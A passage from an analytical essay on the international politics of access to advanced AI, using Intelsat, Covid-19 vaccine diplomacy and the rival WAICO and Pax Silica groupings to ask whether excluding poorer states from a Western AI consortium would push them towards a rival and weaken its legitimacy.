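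By 1984 Intersputnik was using three such satellites, which reached almost every inhabited region except central and western North America. Its television prices were less than half of Intelsat's, and its ground stations were cheaper to build. Yet it had gained only five members since 1972: Afghanistan, Laos, North Korea, South Yemen and Vietnam. All five had communist or Soviet-backed governments, which suggests that Cold War alignment influenced who joined.

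The division between the blocs was less strict than the membership lists suggest. Some governments hedged by using both systems, and Algeria and Iraq used Intersputnik although both had joined Intelsat's interim agreements. The Soviet Union agreed to build an Intelsat-type ground station for the emergency line between Moscow and Washington. When an American-made satellite for India failed in 1982, Moscow let India use a Soviet one free of charge for nearly a year. Evans and Lundgren's *No Heavenly Bodies* also traces satellite links across the Iron Curtain and rejects a history told only as a contest between two sides.

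Intelsat also became more useful to its members as each new one joined, an advantage that cheap television could not overcome. A trader in Accra who wanted to telephone London needed the network that London used, while Intersputnik mainly connected countries that few people outside the Soviet bloc needed to call. The Soviet Union's prospective quota of 0.5% suggests how small its share of international traffic was. Most likely, Intersputnik's late start and poor early coverage let Intelsat build this advantage, and the Cold War then limited Intersputnik's new members to countries friendly to Moscow.

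The analogy with an advisor is weakest here, because a health ministry would get much the same answer about a malaria outbreak whether two countries used the advisor or two hundred. A rival advisor wouldn't have to persuade everyone to switch at once, so it could win customers more easily than Intersputnik did.

Intelsat's more serious competitors came from its own members and their neighbours. In 1965 the United States prohibited American launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat. European countries had their own rocket, Ariane, by 1979 and a regional network, Eutelsat, by 1982. Arab states also set up a regional system in the 1980s. The concessions of 1971 had made such systems easier to start, and most of the states that started them had money and engineers. In 2001 Intelsat became a private company, partly because of competition.

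### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Rose Hadshar use this history to suggest how several governments might run a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant tasks. Such a system could take actions as well as answer questions, so it could do more than an advisor.

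MacAskill and Hadshar draw two main lessons from Intelsat. Weighted voting, with larger majorities for important decisions, can leave the United States in charge while giving its allies some real influence. A small group can also agree on interim terms quickly, as Intelsat's founders did within two years of the first international discussions. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that Intelsat deserves as much attention as the usual models, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, but they don't claim that a joint AGI project is desirable overall.

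MacAskill made the idea much more specific in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", which chiefly means that they don't train very large models without permission. Countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries would vote.

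The United States could settle ordinary matters alone, as it could in 1964. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders would together hold 67% of the votes, so the rest of the world could not stop them if they agreed. To protect the allies against an American takeover, MacAskill would also give every founder access to switches that could shut down the data centres, and would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders.

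Zambia would do better under this plan than if it were simply excluded. If it were in good standing, it would get cheap but restricted use of hosted models, some of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. If every country outside the founding nine qualified for the reserved 10%, Zambia's share would be about 0.04%, and board seats are for countries with more than 1% of the investment. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so the free share might bring Zambia money without a vote. A country not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

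MacAskill concedes that the membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to stop a single country from making all the decisions. He also calls the note a work in progress, expects many details to be wrong and doesn't plan to continue the research.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) doubts that the Intelsat model would deliver a monopoly. Intelsat did not prevent Intersputnik or the regional networks, he points out, and an AGI project would need further measures to prevent competitors. He also thinks that a treaty would take longer to arrange than a company, and that many governments would struggle to find the money. He would prefer one or more AI companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. He acknowledges that this would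 also give poor countries very little influence, and that some countries might find an official collaboration more legitimate.

Another objection, raised by a reader in an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, is that a project with many members could hardly keep its technology from spreading. The reply was that members could share less than Intelsat did, and that countries inside the project would have less reason to build their own systems. The second point is somewhat persuasive for Germany or Japan, but it matters less for Malawi, which could not build a frontier model anyway and might want to use a Chinese one.

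### Rich countries at the front of the queue

Covid-19 vaccines are a more direct test of exclusion from supply. In early 2021, most poor countries wanted vaccines but could not get them, regardless of their views on voting rules.

COVAX was meant to prevent this. The World Health Organization (WHO), the vaccine alliance Gavi and the vaccine development fund CEPI ran it as a common purchasing scheme that aimed to supply two billion doses in 2021. But rich governments also made their own deals with manufacturers. So and Woo (2020), in *Reserving Coronavirus Disease 2019 Vaccines for Global Access*, counted 7.48 billion doses that governments had reserved by mid-November 2020. Just over half were for high-income countries, which had 14% of the world's people.

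Nobody knew which vaccines would work, so it was reasonable to order several. But factories could make only a limited number of doses in the first months, and most of those were already committed to early buyers. COVAX had to raise money before it could sign contracts, so it ordered later. It also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, and India held back exports when infections surged there in the spring of 2021. COVAX shipped its billionth dose in January 2022, by which time it had hoped to have shipped two billion.

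China filled much of the gap. By its own count, it had provided about two billion doses to more than 120 countries by then, although some of those doses went through COVAX, so its total overlaps with COVAX's. China sold most of the doses, and Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Turkey were among the largest customers. The poorest African countries received far fewer. As with Pax Silica, countries with something to offer in return had a better chance of getting supplies.

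Russia delivered much less of its Sputnik V vaccine than it promised. The second dose differed from the first, and factories struggled to produce enough of it. Argentina, one of the first foreign customers, was still waiting for second doses in July 2021, when an Argentine official's letter of complaint leaked to the press.

### How well the rival vaccines worked

The main Chinese vaccines were less effective than the best Western ones but much better than no vaccine. *Effectiveness of an Inactivated SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine in Chile* (Jara et al., 2021) followed about ten million people and found that two doses of CoronaVac, made by the Chinese company Sinovac, prevented about 66% of Covid-19 cases, 88% of hospital admissions and 86% of deaths.

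Hong Kong used both CoronaVac and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which allows a closer comparison. *Vaccine Effectiveness of One, Two, and Three Doses of BNT162b2 and CoronaVac* (McMenamin et al., 2022) found that two doses of CoronaVac gave people over 60 about 70% protection against severe illness or death, compared with 89% for Pfizer-BioNTech. A third dose almost closed the gap. Sputnik V's developers reported 92% efficacy against symptomatic illness in their trial, but outside scientists questioned the data and the WHO did not authorise the vaccine during the pandemic.

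Chile's government was right not to wait for something better. A ministry without access to a superhuman advisor might likewise take a weaker model that it could have immediately.

### Customers who moved on

Many countries that turned to China for vaccines in the emergency switched suppliers when they could. Chile gave most people who had received CoronaVac a booster from AstraZeneca or Pfizer-BioNTech. Brazil's health ministry also preferred Pfizer-BioNTech for boosters, and Indonesia gave Moderna boosters to health workers who had started with CoronaVac. China's vaccine exports fell steeply in 2022, partly because demand was falling everywhere.

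China did gain some goodwill. *Vaccine Diplomacy* (Barham, Daly and colleagues, 2023) reports on surveys conducted more than once in six Latin American countries. People who received a vaccine came to have more trust in the government of the country that developed it, and the increase lasted. Telling vaccinated people how many doses each country had supplied also raised their trust in the larger suppliers. China gained the most in both cases. But higher trust in a survey does not necessarily lead to a change in foreign policy, and the same region was turning to Western boosters.

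The evidence about what governments did comes mostly from single cases. Nicaragua switched its diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to China in December 2021 and received Chinese vaccines within days, but its government had been quarrelling with Washington for years. Paraguay kept its ties with Taiwan despite a vaccine shortage. In March 2022 Argentina, Hungary and Serbia, all early buyers of Sputnik V, voted at the UN to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine. These votes suggest that gratitude for the vaccine had limits, although a vote about a war is a harsh test of it.

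The later AI groupings don't follow the pattern of vaccine supply either. Brazil and Indonesia signed the WAICO agreement, but Chile and Argentina joined Pax Silica. Five years and several elections had passed by then, so this is weak evidence about the vaccines' effect. Still, it is hard to find a country that moved permanently into China's camp because of the 2021 shortage.

A longer exclusion from an advisor might have more lasting effects. A ministry that has trained its staff on one AI system and connected its records to it would find switching slow and expensive, whereas a vaccine buyer can change brands at the next booster. The vaccine shortage ended within about a year for most countries because factories caught up, but the owners of an advisor could keep a country out for as long as they liked.

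It is also harder to exclude a country from an advisor than from vaccines, because an answer can be copied and a dose can be used only once. If Kenya had access and Zambia did not, Kenya could easily pass on what it had learned about a crop disease. Zambia could even ask Kenya to put its debt questions to the advisor, though it would have to show Kenya its financial accounts. New answers would still need scarce computing power, so an owner that served its own ministries first would be rationing answers much as rich countries rationed vaccines.

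## Whether exclusion pushes states to a rival

Many governments that could not get Western vaccines in 2021 bought Chinese ones and later switched to Western boosters, but few shifted their allegiance to China. The difference between using a country's products and joining its side matters for the argument against exclusion, because a ministry that downloads a Chinese model does not give a rival consortium the members or money it needs.

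WAICO is the closest thing to such a body. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, describes the main articles of its agreement more clearly than the official announcements did. Members decide by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those present and voting, so China has no veto. If all 38 signatories ratify, a valid meeting needs 26 members, and 18 of them could pass a decision. Dues follow the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, which has a special class for the poorest countries. A member can leave on a year's notice, and none of the terms Magliveras describes stops it from joining other groups. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and China and Russia appear to have ratified already.

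| Case | Offer | Who could withdraw it | Price | Vote for members | Exclusivity | Delivered | What states did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's training offers | 5,000 places, weather warnings | China | No fee reported | None | No | Small courses; warnings in several countries | Sent officials, kept Western ties |
| WAICO | Standards, cooperation, help finding suppliers | Mainly China | Annual dues, not yet set | Consensus, then two-thirds | None known | Not yet operating | 38 signed |
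| Chinese open-weight models | Model weights | Nobody, once downloaded | Free, plus hardware | None | No | Models a few months behind the best | Used them, even inside Pax Silica |
| Pax Silica | Investment and supply-chain projects | United States | Promises on trade and security | None known | In a draft letter | Little money confirmed | 25 signed; one also joined WAICO |
| European, UN and Indian offers | Labs, grants, discussion | Donors | Mostly free | In UN bodies | No | University labs; UN fund still empty | Took the help; some joined WAICO |
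| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Hosted frontier models | United States or Anthropic | $50 per million output tokens | None | No | Three days of access, then a cut-off | Complained and lobbied for its return |
| Intelsat | Telephone and television links | Its members, under an American majority | Share of costs | By use; 61% American at first | Yes, in the early rules | A worldwide network | Joined, then bargained |
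| Intersputnik | Cheaper television links | Soviet Union | Under half of Intelsat's in 1981 | One each | None known | Poor coverage at first | Mostly Soviet allies joined |
| Chinese Covid-19 vaccines | About two billion doses | China | Mostly sold | None | No general demand | Most of what it promised | Bought them, then often switched |

### Buying and joining

Governments usually took what they could from both suppliers. Algeria and Iraq used both satellite systems, Singapore built on a Chinese model while belonging to an American-led group, and Kazakhstan signed with all sides. Intelsat's early rules and the State Department's draft letter called for exclusivity, but no state is known to have lost its place because of either.

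Price explains a good deal of the buying. In July 2026, a million tokens of output cost $0.87 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Claude Mythos, according to Kapoor and Saad of India's Institute for Competitiveness. (V4 Pro had cost four times as much during the June cut-off.) If a model at less than a fiftieth of the price is good enough for the job, a ministry could prefer it even with no grievance about being excluded.

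Vaccines are the only case in which a shortage clearly came before the purchases. Buyers faced an emergency, and the Chinese vaccines worked fairly well. Countries that wanted satellite links in the 1960s had no such substitute, so they accepted a tiny share of Intelsat's votes. Today's AI market has good substitutes, but most countries have not yet lost access to Western models for more than three weeks.

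Pax Silica and WAICO offer different things, so a mining country could want both an American refinery and Chinese training places without seeing a conflict. But the Jerusalem Post's *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, a Reuters report, describes Washington's aims as including less reliance on adversaries for AI models, as well as for minerals and chips. If American officials enforced that strictly, Singapore's national model would cause friction with Washington.

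### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote about choices like these in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Dissatisfied customers of a firm or members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Managers pay more attention to complaints from people who could plausibly leave.

But exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman thought this had happened on Nigeria's railways. When lorries began to compete for freight, the customers who cared most about good service switched to them. The railway lost its most demanding critics and could manage without their money because the state covered its losses, so the service stayed bad.

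Being able to threaten to leave helped Intelsat's European members, who won their big concessions only when they could expect to build their own systems soon.

Zambia would be in a weaker position with an advisor it had never been allowed to use, because it couldn't threaten to leave and would have no meeting at which to complain. A rival would help Zambia only if the Western owners minded losing it as a possible member. A rival would help existing members much more. A member such as Brazil could ask the Western owners for a larger quota of questions and mention that Shanghai had offered one.

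A member that also belongs to the rival can leave quickly, so the owners have to take its complaints seriously. If they ban double membership, leaving becomes riskier and the owners can ignore more of its complaints. This gives them a reason unrelated to security to demand exclusivity. A state facing such a ban could reasonably ask for a vote in exchange.

If dissatisfied members did leave, those who stayed could end up like the railway's remaining customers. Brazil and Indonesia would probably leave first, since they have the most to offer a rival. Togo would then lose the two governments best able to argue for better terms.

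The owners of the technology can also refuse to take part. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* notes that the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, failed to get the United States to join without weighted voting. If a consortium gave Zambia an equal vote, the United States might prefer to keep the advisor for itself.

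### When states go elsewhere

Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, describe how states use one international body to challenge another. Their definition requires an existing body with established rules and a dissatisfied coalition, which can include outsiders, that moves its activity to another body with conflicting rules or practices. The coalition may use a body that already exists (regime shifting) or create a new one (competitive regime creation). They offer this as a way of describing cases and don't claim to have tested its causes.

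They do describe a likely sequence, in which the coalition first tries and fails to change the old body from within. If the coalition has no alternative, the old body carries on as before. If it has one and can credibly threaten to use it, the old body normally gives way. A contest becomes possible when the old body's leaders don't believe the threat, or when someone with a veto blocks the concession.

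The World Health Organization misjudged a threat of this kind in the late 1990s. Critics of its vaccine work tried to move a vaccine programme to the World Bank, and the WHO closed the programme in response. In 2000 a coalition that included the Gates Foundation set up Gavi outside the WHO, and the WHO lost much of its authority over vaccines. The owners of an advisor could make the same mistake, because governments with no real alternative also have a motive to claim one.

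A new international body doesn't always divide states into camps. Germany led the founding of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009 because it thought the older International Energy Agency paid too little attention to renewables. The United States opposed the new agency but had signed up by January 2013, along with all but two of the older agency's other members.

Rich countries led or backed the challenges that Morse and Keohane examine in detail. Morse and Keohane argue that weak states may manage only a symbolic protest by themselves, though it can change opinions over time. Excluded states like Zambia would therefore not create a rival consortium. China or another country with chips and engineers would have to create one, for its own reasons, and excluding poorer states would mostly affect how many members the consortium attracted.

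WAICO does not yet fit the definition very well. Its agreement calls for convergence with the UN's work, and it has made no rules that conflict with anyone's. Pax Silica also cannot be the established body that China set out to challenge, because China proposed WAICO first. But WAICO would give states excluded from an advisor an existing organisation to join, which is much easier than founding one.

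### A small decision model

A simple sum shows how these considerations interact. Suppose a state scores each option like this:

*value = (quality of access × chance that access lasts) + worth of a vote − price − penalties*

The numbers that follow are invented. Quality means improvement over the free models a state could download anyway, so joining neither consortium scores 0.

The Western advisor has a quality of 100 and an 80% chance of lasting. It comes without a vote and costs 20, so it scores 100 × 0.8 − 20 = 60. The rival's advisor has a quality of 80 and a 70% chance of lasting. It comes with a vote worth 5 and costs 10, so it scores 80 × 0.7 + 5 − 10 = 51.

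A state that joins both uses the Western advisor while it lasts and falls back on the rival's if it loses Western access. The fallback adds 20% of 56, or about 11, to the Western advisor's 80. With the vote and both prices included, the total is 66. (This assumes that the two cut-offs are unrelated. In a war over Taiwan they might come in the same week.)

| Choice | Rival's quality is 80 | Rival's quality is 20 |
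|---|---|---|
| Western consortium | 60 | 60 |
| Western consortium on poor terms | 15 | 15 |
| Rival | 51 | 9 |
| Both, when allowed | 66 | 58 |
| Both, with a penalty of 30 | 36 | 28 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

With a small gap and no pressure, the state joins both. If the Western owners impose a 30-point penalty on any state that joins the rival, perhaps by refusing it chips, the state stays with the West alone. Even a mild penalty would work, because joining both was only 6 points better than joining the West alone. The argument against exclusion holds in this case, because a state excluded by the West altogether goes to the rival, whose 51 points are far better than nothing.

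However, a small loss of confidence can reverse the forced choice. If the state's confidence that Western access will last falls from 80% to 70%, the Western score drops to 50, just below the rival's, and the same demand drives the state away. The June cut-off may have had this effect on some governments. In comments that CEIAS collected, Veronika Blablová says quick changes in American policy could make China look like the more stable and predictable partner.

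China's reliability is also in doubt, both because of Beijing's draft export controls and for commercial reasons. Alicia García Herrero, an economist writing in the same collection, points out that companies can't charge much for models whose weights anyone can download, and doubts that Chinese developers will have the money to keep competing. If the rival's chance of lasting fell to 60%, its score would drop to 43.

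A large gap changes the results more. When the rival's quality is only 20, joining both isn't worth the extra fee, and the state chooses the West even without a penalty. It would also accept much worse terms from the West. The "poor terms" in the table, a 60% chance of lasting and a price of 45, leave the state with 15, which is still more than the 9 it would get from the rival. With a small gap, the rival's offer would be much better than these terms.

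Morse and Keohane describe a real bargain of this kind. Rich countries wanted stronger patent protection than they could get from the World Intellectual Property Organization, where every country had one vote, so they moved the issue into world trade talks. Developing countries disliked the resulting agreement but accepted it in 1994, because refusing meant losing the benefits of lower tariffs and they had no comparable trading system to join.

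An excluded state would still join the rival when the gap is large, since 9 points is better than 0. But it would be 51 points worse off than with ordinary Western access, so it would have a strong motive to get that access some other way. It might offer minerals or promise to drop Chinese suppliers, as G42 did in the Emirates. An official in Accra might buy an account through a company in a country that has access.

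More capable states could try to steal or copy the system. The Soviet Union spied on the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War. After Congress cut Britain off from nuclear cooperation in 1946, Britain built its own bomb, and it regained American help in 1958. The formula doesn't include resentment, but a government that knew what it was missing would probably be very resentful, and might support the rival's positions at the UN even if the rival's advisor was poor.

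Today's gap is measured in months, which for most public services is closer to the first column than the second. The owners of an advisor far ahead of everyone else would be in the second column. They could treat outsiders badly for some time without losing many to a rival, and would have more to fear from theft.

### States that do not fit

Exclusion best explains why heavily sanctioned states such as Russia, Iran and Cuba joined WAICO. They had few Western offers to turn down, while other members had several. Magliveras lists Kenya and South Africa among the first 29 signatories, and both already had British and Canadian help with AI.

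Those 29 states signed 15 days after Fable 5 returned, and eight more had signed by the end of July, so Western models were available again when they signed. The cut-off may still have persuaded some of them, but a treaty usually takes more than a month to prepare.

The model can explain why these members joined even if nobody excluded them. If Brazil valued a vote at 20 points instead of 5, it would score the rival's offer at 66 and the West's at 60, so it would choose the rival even if it could join only one. A Western consortium could compete for Brazil by offering votes, but a larger quota of questions might do little.

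Some leaders also wanted things that the formula leaves out, such as a regional office for Kazakhstan or customers for Russia's own models. Xinhua reported that at the opening in Shanghai, Kazakhstan's President Tokayev praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI. Kazakhstan shares a long border with China, so he has reasons to say this that have little to do with Claude.

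About 130 UN members have joined neither WAICO nor Pax Silica. It helps explain this that joining WAICO currently adds almost nothing to a state's access to AI, since anyone can download Chinese weights without joining. Members get a vote and some meetings, but they pay dues and may displease the United States. A rival that owned an advisor and reserved it for members would attract many more states, so WAICO's slow growth is weak evidence of how states would respond to such an offer.

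Mexico is a useful example because Washington's supply-chain group left it out. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* records criticism of the group for omitting both Canada and Mexico. Neither country joined WAICO at its founding. The only countries outside Africa and Asia to sign on 16 July were Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). But Mexicans can still buy American AI, so being left out of the group has harmed them much less than being refused an advisor would.

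India had more reason than Mexico to turn to a rival. It lost access to Fable 5 in June along with everyone else, and a few weeks later Kapoor and Saad concluded that American models were not a particularly secure option for India and that Chinese models were cheaper and easier to adapt. They still expected India to hesitate to use Chinese models because of its long-running tensions with China, and recommended a mix of suppliers while it develops its own AI. In November, India signed the San Francisco Declaration with the government that had cut off its access.

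## Effects of a rival consortium on the advisor's legitimacy

A government can keep buying from a supplier while rejecting the supplier's right to set the rules. Signing the San Francisco Declaration did not commit India to the view that Washington had been entitled to cut off its access. Membership lists therefore can't show whether a Western consortium would have the right to decide who uses a superhuman advisor, or whether a rival would weaken that right.

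### A standard for global institutions

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. They define ruling as making rules and penalizing those who break them or rewarding those who keep them, as the World Trade Organization does.

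An advisor that only sold answers would not rule anyone, but its owners might. Cutting off AI-related trade with countries that train very large models without permission, as MacAskill proposes, would be a form of rule.

Buchanan and Keohane deliberately ask for less than justice. People disagree about what justice requires, and progress towards it depends on institutions that work, so an unfair institution can still deserve support while its critics try to reform it. Their standard has five parts:

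- **Democratic consent:** democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to agree to the institution.
- **Minimal moral acceptability:** it does not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights.
- **Comparative benefit:** it provides benefits that people could not otherwise get.
- **Institutional integrity:** its conduct roughly matches its own procedures and stated goals.
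- **Openness to informed challenge:** outsiders can get the information they need to judge it, and can dispute its goals and whom it answers to.

They treat the first four as strong presumptions and allow for exceptions.

### An advisor for members only

The nine founders in MacAskill's plan are all democracies, so his project would start with some democratic consent. Brazil, India and Zambia also hold competitive elections, and a consortium that shut them out would lack their consent. Buchanan and Keohane don't require every democracy to agree, but they see a danger in relying on the rich ones, because democratic governments answer to their own voters and tend to neglect foreigners. The World Bank, for example, has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors.

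Companies complicate consent further. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a survey of research, suggests that democratic legitimacy may depend heavily on what kind of body adopts AI rules and where it gets its authority. If a developer's managers decided which questions the advisor would refuse, a voter in Ohio would have little influence over that choice and a voter in Lusaka would have none.

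It is harder to show that refusing Zambia an account would be a serious injustice. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", the assumption that an institution must do something just because it can and nobody else is doing it. Subsistence is on their short list of basic rights, so the hardest case for the owners would be a famine that the advisor could help prevent at almost no cost. Even then, somebody would have to show that the duty fell on the consortium. That would be much easier if the consortium had also stopped Zambia from getting a comparable system elsewhere, for example by denying it chips.

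The owners could pass the integrity test fairly easily by claiming only to serve the consortium's members. They would fail it if they claimed to serve humanity but took questions from only nine countries. A consortium that made the narrower claim would be more likely to fail because of how it admitted members. Buchanan and Keohane cite research by Randall Stone, who found that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund enforced its lending conditions less strictly on countries with powerful patrons. A consortium that said it admitted states on safety grounds, but accepted Zambia for its copper and refused Malawi, would be applying its own rules unevenly in much the same way.

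Defenders of a small membership can point to many effective clubs. NATO has no obligation to give Zambia a vote. The Basel Committee has members from only 28 jurisdictions, yet many other countries have adopted its banking standards. Small groups decide faster and keep secrets better, and both would matter greatly to a consortium guarding the weights of a superhuman AI. Buchanan and Keohane also don't insist that everyone affected by an institution take part in judging it.

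This is a good defence of a club that governs only its members, but a weaker one for a club like the Financial Action Task Force, whose roughly forty members set standards against money laundering and publicly list countries that fall short. Many listed countries are not members, and being listed can make it harder for their banks to do business abroad. The task force does publish its standards and country reports, so a listed government can argue back. A consortium that restricted outsiders' chips or training runs would owe them at least as much explanation.

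### What a rival would change

A rival consortium bears most directly on comparative benefit, one of Buchanan and Keohane's criteria for legitimacy. An institution's legitimacy comes into question under this criterion when a feasible alternative would provide significantly greater benefits, as long as the alternative is at least minimally morally acceptable and switching to it would not be excessively burdensome.

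They don't explain how to add up benefits that differ from country to country. Zambia gets almost nothing from a Western advisor it can't use, so nearly any working rival would be better for it. Japan would lose by switching. A rival would therefore do little to weaken the consortium's claim on Japan, but it would give Zambia a much better reason to ignore a Western request not to buy Chinese AI.

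A rival could also weaken the case for narrow membership. Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution with serious faults may still be legitimate if nothing better is feasible, the situation without it would be grim, and it has the means and the will to improve. MacAskill similarly defends his plan's narrow membership as perhaps the only feasible option. That defence would be much less convincing if a second consortium had admitted eighty countries and still worked. This would be true even if the rival's answers were worse, because it would have shown that a wider membership was possible.

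But a rival could also strengthen the Western claim. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a weak state's consent means much when refusing would do it serious harm, as with membership of the WTO. If Kenya could get a decent advisor and a vote from Shanghai, and still chose the Western advisor, which gave it no vote, its consent would mean more than if it had no alternative. The Western owners would lose this advantage if they punished states for joining the rival, since Kenya's choice would no longer be free.

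Perhaps most states would be content with access and no vote. Many governments joined Intelsat despite its American majority, and governments in the UN's consultations put capacity-building first. If a health minister in Dodoma would rather be able to ask ten thousand more questions a day than have a seat on a board, a philosopher would be a little presumptuous to tell her she has chosen badly.

Her satisfaction would show that the advisor served her country's interests. Buchanan and Keohane distinguish that from the right to rule, partly because interests change. She might no longer be satisfied if the advisor gave bad advice on a vaccine and nobody would explain why. Their standard requires that she, and critics outside her government, can find out how the owners run the advisor and press them to change it. Access without a vote could meet that standard, but an account the owners could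 close without giving reasons would not.

### Would the rival be any better?

WAICO is the only available model for a rival consortium. Its voting rules are fairly generous, according to Magliveras's account of the treaty, because China has no veto. No Western plan discussed so far would give Zambia as much formal influence.

However, WAICO's members would vote in an organisation that owns no AI. If a Chinese company built an advisor and WAICO's members only used it, their votes might have as little effect as Mongolia's did in Intersputnik. In the collection published by CEIAS, Veronika Blablová attributes WAICO's appeal to its potential to offer its members AI capabilities. Until it offers those capabilities, it can't meet the comparative benefit test, however fair its votes are.

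WAICO would also have to let outsiders examine it, and so far even the text of its treaty is hard to find. Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders need to judge it. WAICO is too new to be fairly accused of that, but a rival that kept its rules and its model's training secret would be open to the same complaint as the Western owners.

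Critics of WAICO also object that authoritarian members add numbers without adding legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane would agree, since they argue that a government that systematically violates its own citizens' rights is illegitimate and so has no legitimacy to pass on. The signatures of Belarus, Cuba and Iran therefore add nothing to WAICO's claim to legitimacy, and Michael Caster's worry about state control of information is a reason to count some of them against it. By the same reasoning, Pax Silica gains little from the signature of Qatar, a monarchy.

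The rival still matters despite this objection, for two reasons. First, Brazil, Kenya and South Africa have also signed, and their consent counts for something. Second, an alternative only has to be minimally acceptable to put pressure on the existing institution. A rival advisor that gave sound advice on malaria would probably meet that standard even with Belarus on its board, but one that helped the Cuban police identify dissidents would not.

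### Answers that outsiders cannot check

A country outside the WTO can at least read the WTO's rules. An advisor's main product is its answers, and human experts often couldn't confirm those of a superhuman one. Some answers would still be easy to test. Zambia could try a recommended treatment for cassava disease on one field. But if it signed a trade agreement that the advisor recommended, it might never find out how it would have done under a different one.

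Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. The buyer can reasonably conclude that something is wrong. An excluded state would be worse off than a buyer who can at least test-drive the car, because it couldn't use the advisor itself and would hear only the answers that members chose to repeat.

This would be a problem even if the advisor were perfectly honest. A trade ministry could ask it twenty questions about Zambian tariffs and publish the one answer that helped its case. The same could happen with a forecast of who would suffer most from climate change, or a judgement about which side was preparing for war. Zambia would be right to be suspicious even without evidence that the owners had tampered with the model.

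The owners would have a good reason to keep some things secret, since a full inspection might help someone steal the weights. Buchanan and Keohane accept that institutions can sometimes justify secrecy, but they want the burden of proof to fall on those who keep the secrets. The owners could reduce suspicion without releasing the weights. In a dispute, for example, they could give both sides a full record of the questions the advisor was asked and let Zambia ask its own.

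Suppose a rival advisor exists and both advisors estimate how much Zambia can afford to pay its creditors over ten years. The figures are invented. Each advisor forecasts Zambia's average yearly exports, then recommends what share could safely go to debt.

| | Western advisor | Rival advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Average exports a year | $12 billion | $10 billion |
| Safe share for debt | 15% | 12% |
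| Payments a year | $1.8 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Payments over ten years | $18 billion | $12 billion |

Western creditors quote the first total and Zambia quotes the second. If the rival had also used 15%, its total would have been $15 billion, so about half of the $6 billion gap comes from the export forecasts. These depend mostly on the price of copper, and it will be clear which was closer only after the negotiations are over. The other half comes from the choice between 12% and 15%, which is partly a judgement about how many nurses a poor country should do without to pay its debts, and greater intelligence would not settle that judgement.

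Without the rival, Zambia would have had no obvious place to start challenging a figure of $18 billion from a system much cleverer than its own economists. Now it knows that the dispute is about copper and nurses. Buchanan and Keohane think that legitimacy depends on outside groups that check an institution's information and whose interests differ from its own. A rival advisor could do some of this checking. People would defer less readily to the Western advisor, but its owners would have a better claim to be believed if its reasoning held up against the rival's.

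The second opinion could cause a delay if each side insists on its own advisor's number, and that would probably hurt Zambia more than its creditors. The rival also has a stake in the result, because China is one of Zambia's largest creditors. Both sets of owners want Zambia to pay, so if both advisors had given a total of $18 billion, their agreement would have been weak evidence that the figure was right. If both predicted that a river Zambia shares with its neighbours would flood in March, Zambia could be much more confident, because neither owner would gain from a false alarm. Even then, two systems trained on the same faulty river records might make the same mistake.

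### Whom people in developing countries trust

Whether people would actually accept a Western advisor is a separate question, and opinion polls give some indication. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. The percentages below cover eight developing countries and come from *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025).

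| Country surveyed | Trust own country | Trust United States | Trust China | Trust European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 46 | 79 | 79 | 72 |
| Kenya | 54 | 62 | 61 | 58 |
| South Africa | 64 | 50 | 57 | 42 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 54 | 64 | 58 |
| India | 89 | 64 | 27 | 44 |
| Mexico | 50 | 24 | 38 | 35 |
| Brazil | 36 | 35 | 32 | 26 |
| Argentina | 33 | 35 | 39 | 31 |

Public opinion differs too much between these countries for the United States or China to rely on it. Nigerians trusted everyone abroad, Brazilians trusted hardly anyone, and Indians strongly preferred the United States to China. Public trust also poorly predicted what governments did next. Brazil joined WAICO at its founding, but Mexico did not, even though Mexicans trusted China more than the United States.

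The figures for Nigeria and Kenya support another argument against giving every state a vote, which is that a government's vote does not give its people a say. In both countries, people trusted their own country less than they trusted any of the three foreign powers. So a Nigerian might reasonably prefer that an American or a European decide how the advisor works.

But an American official has no duty to consider what Nigerians want, and Nigerians can't vote her out. India, Indonesia and South Africa also show the opposite pattern, so the argument can't justify leaving out developing countries in general. Buchanan and Keohane would look for ways to hear from people as well as their governments. A consortium could let Nigerian universities and newspapers test the advisor and publish the results, whether or not Nigeria's government had a seat.

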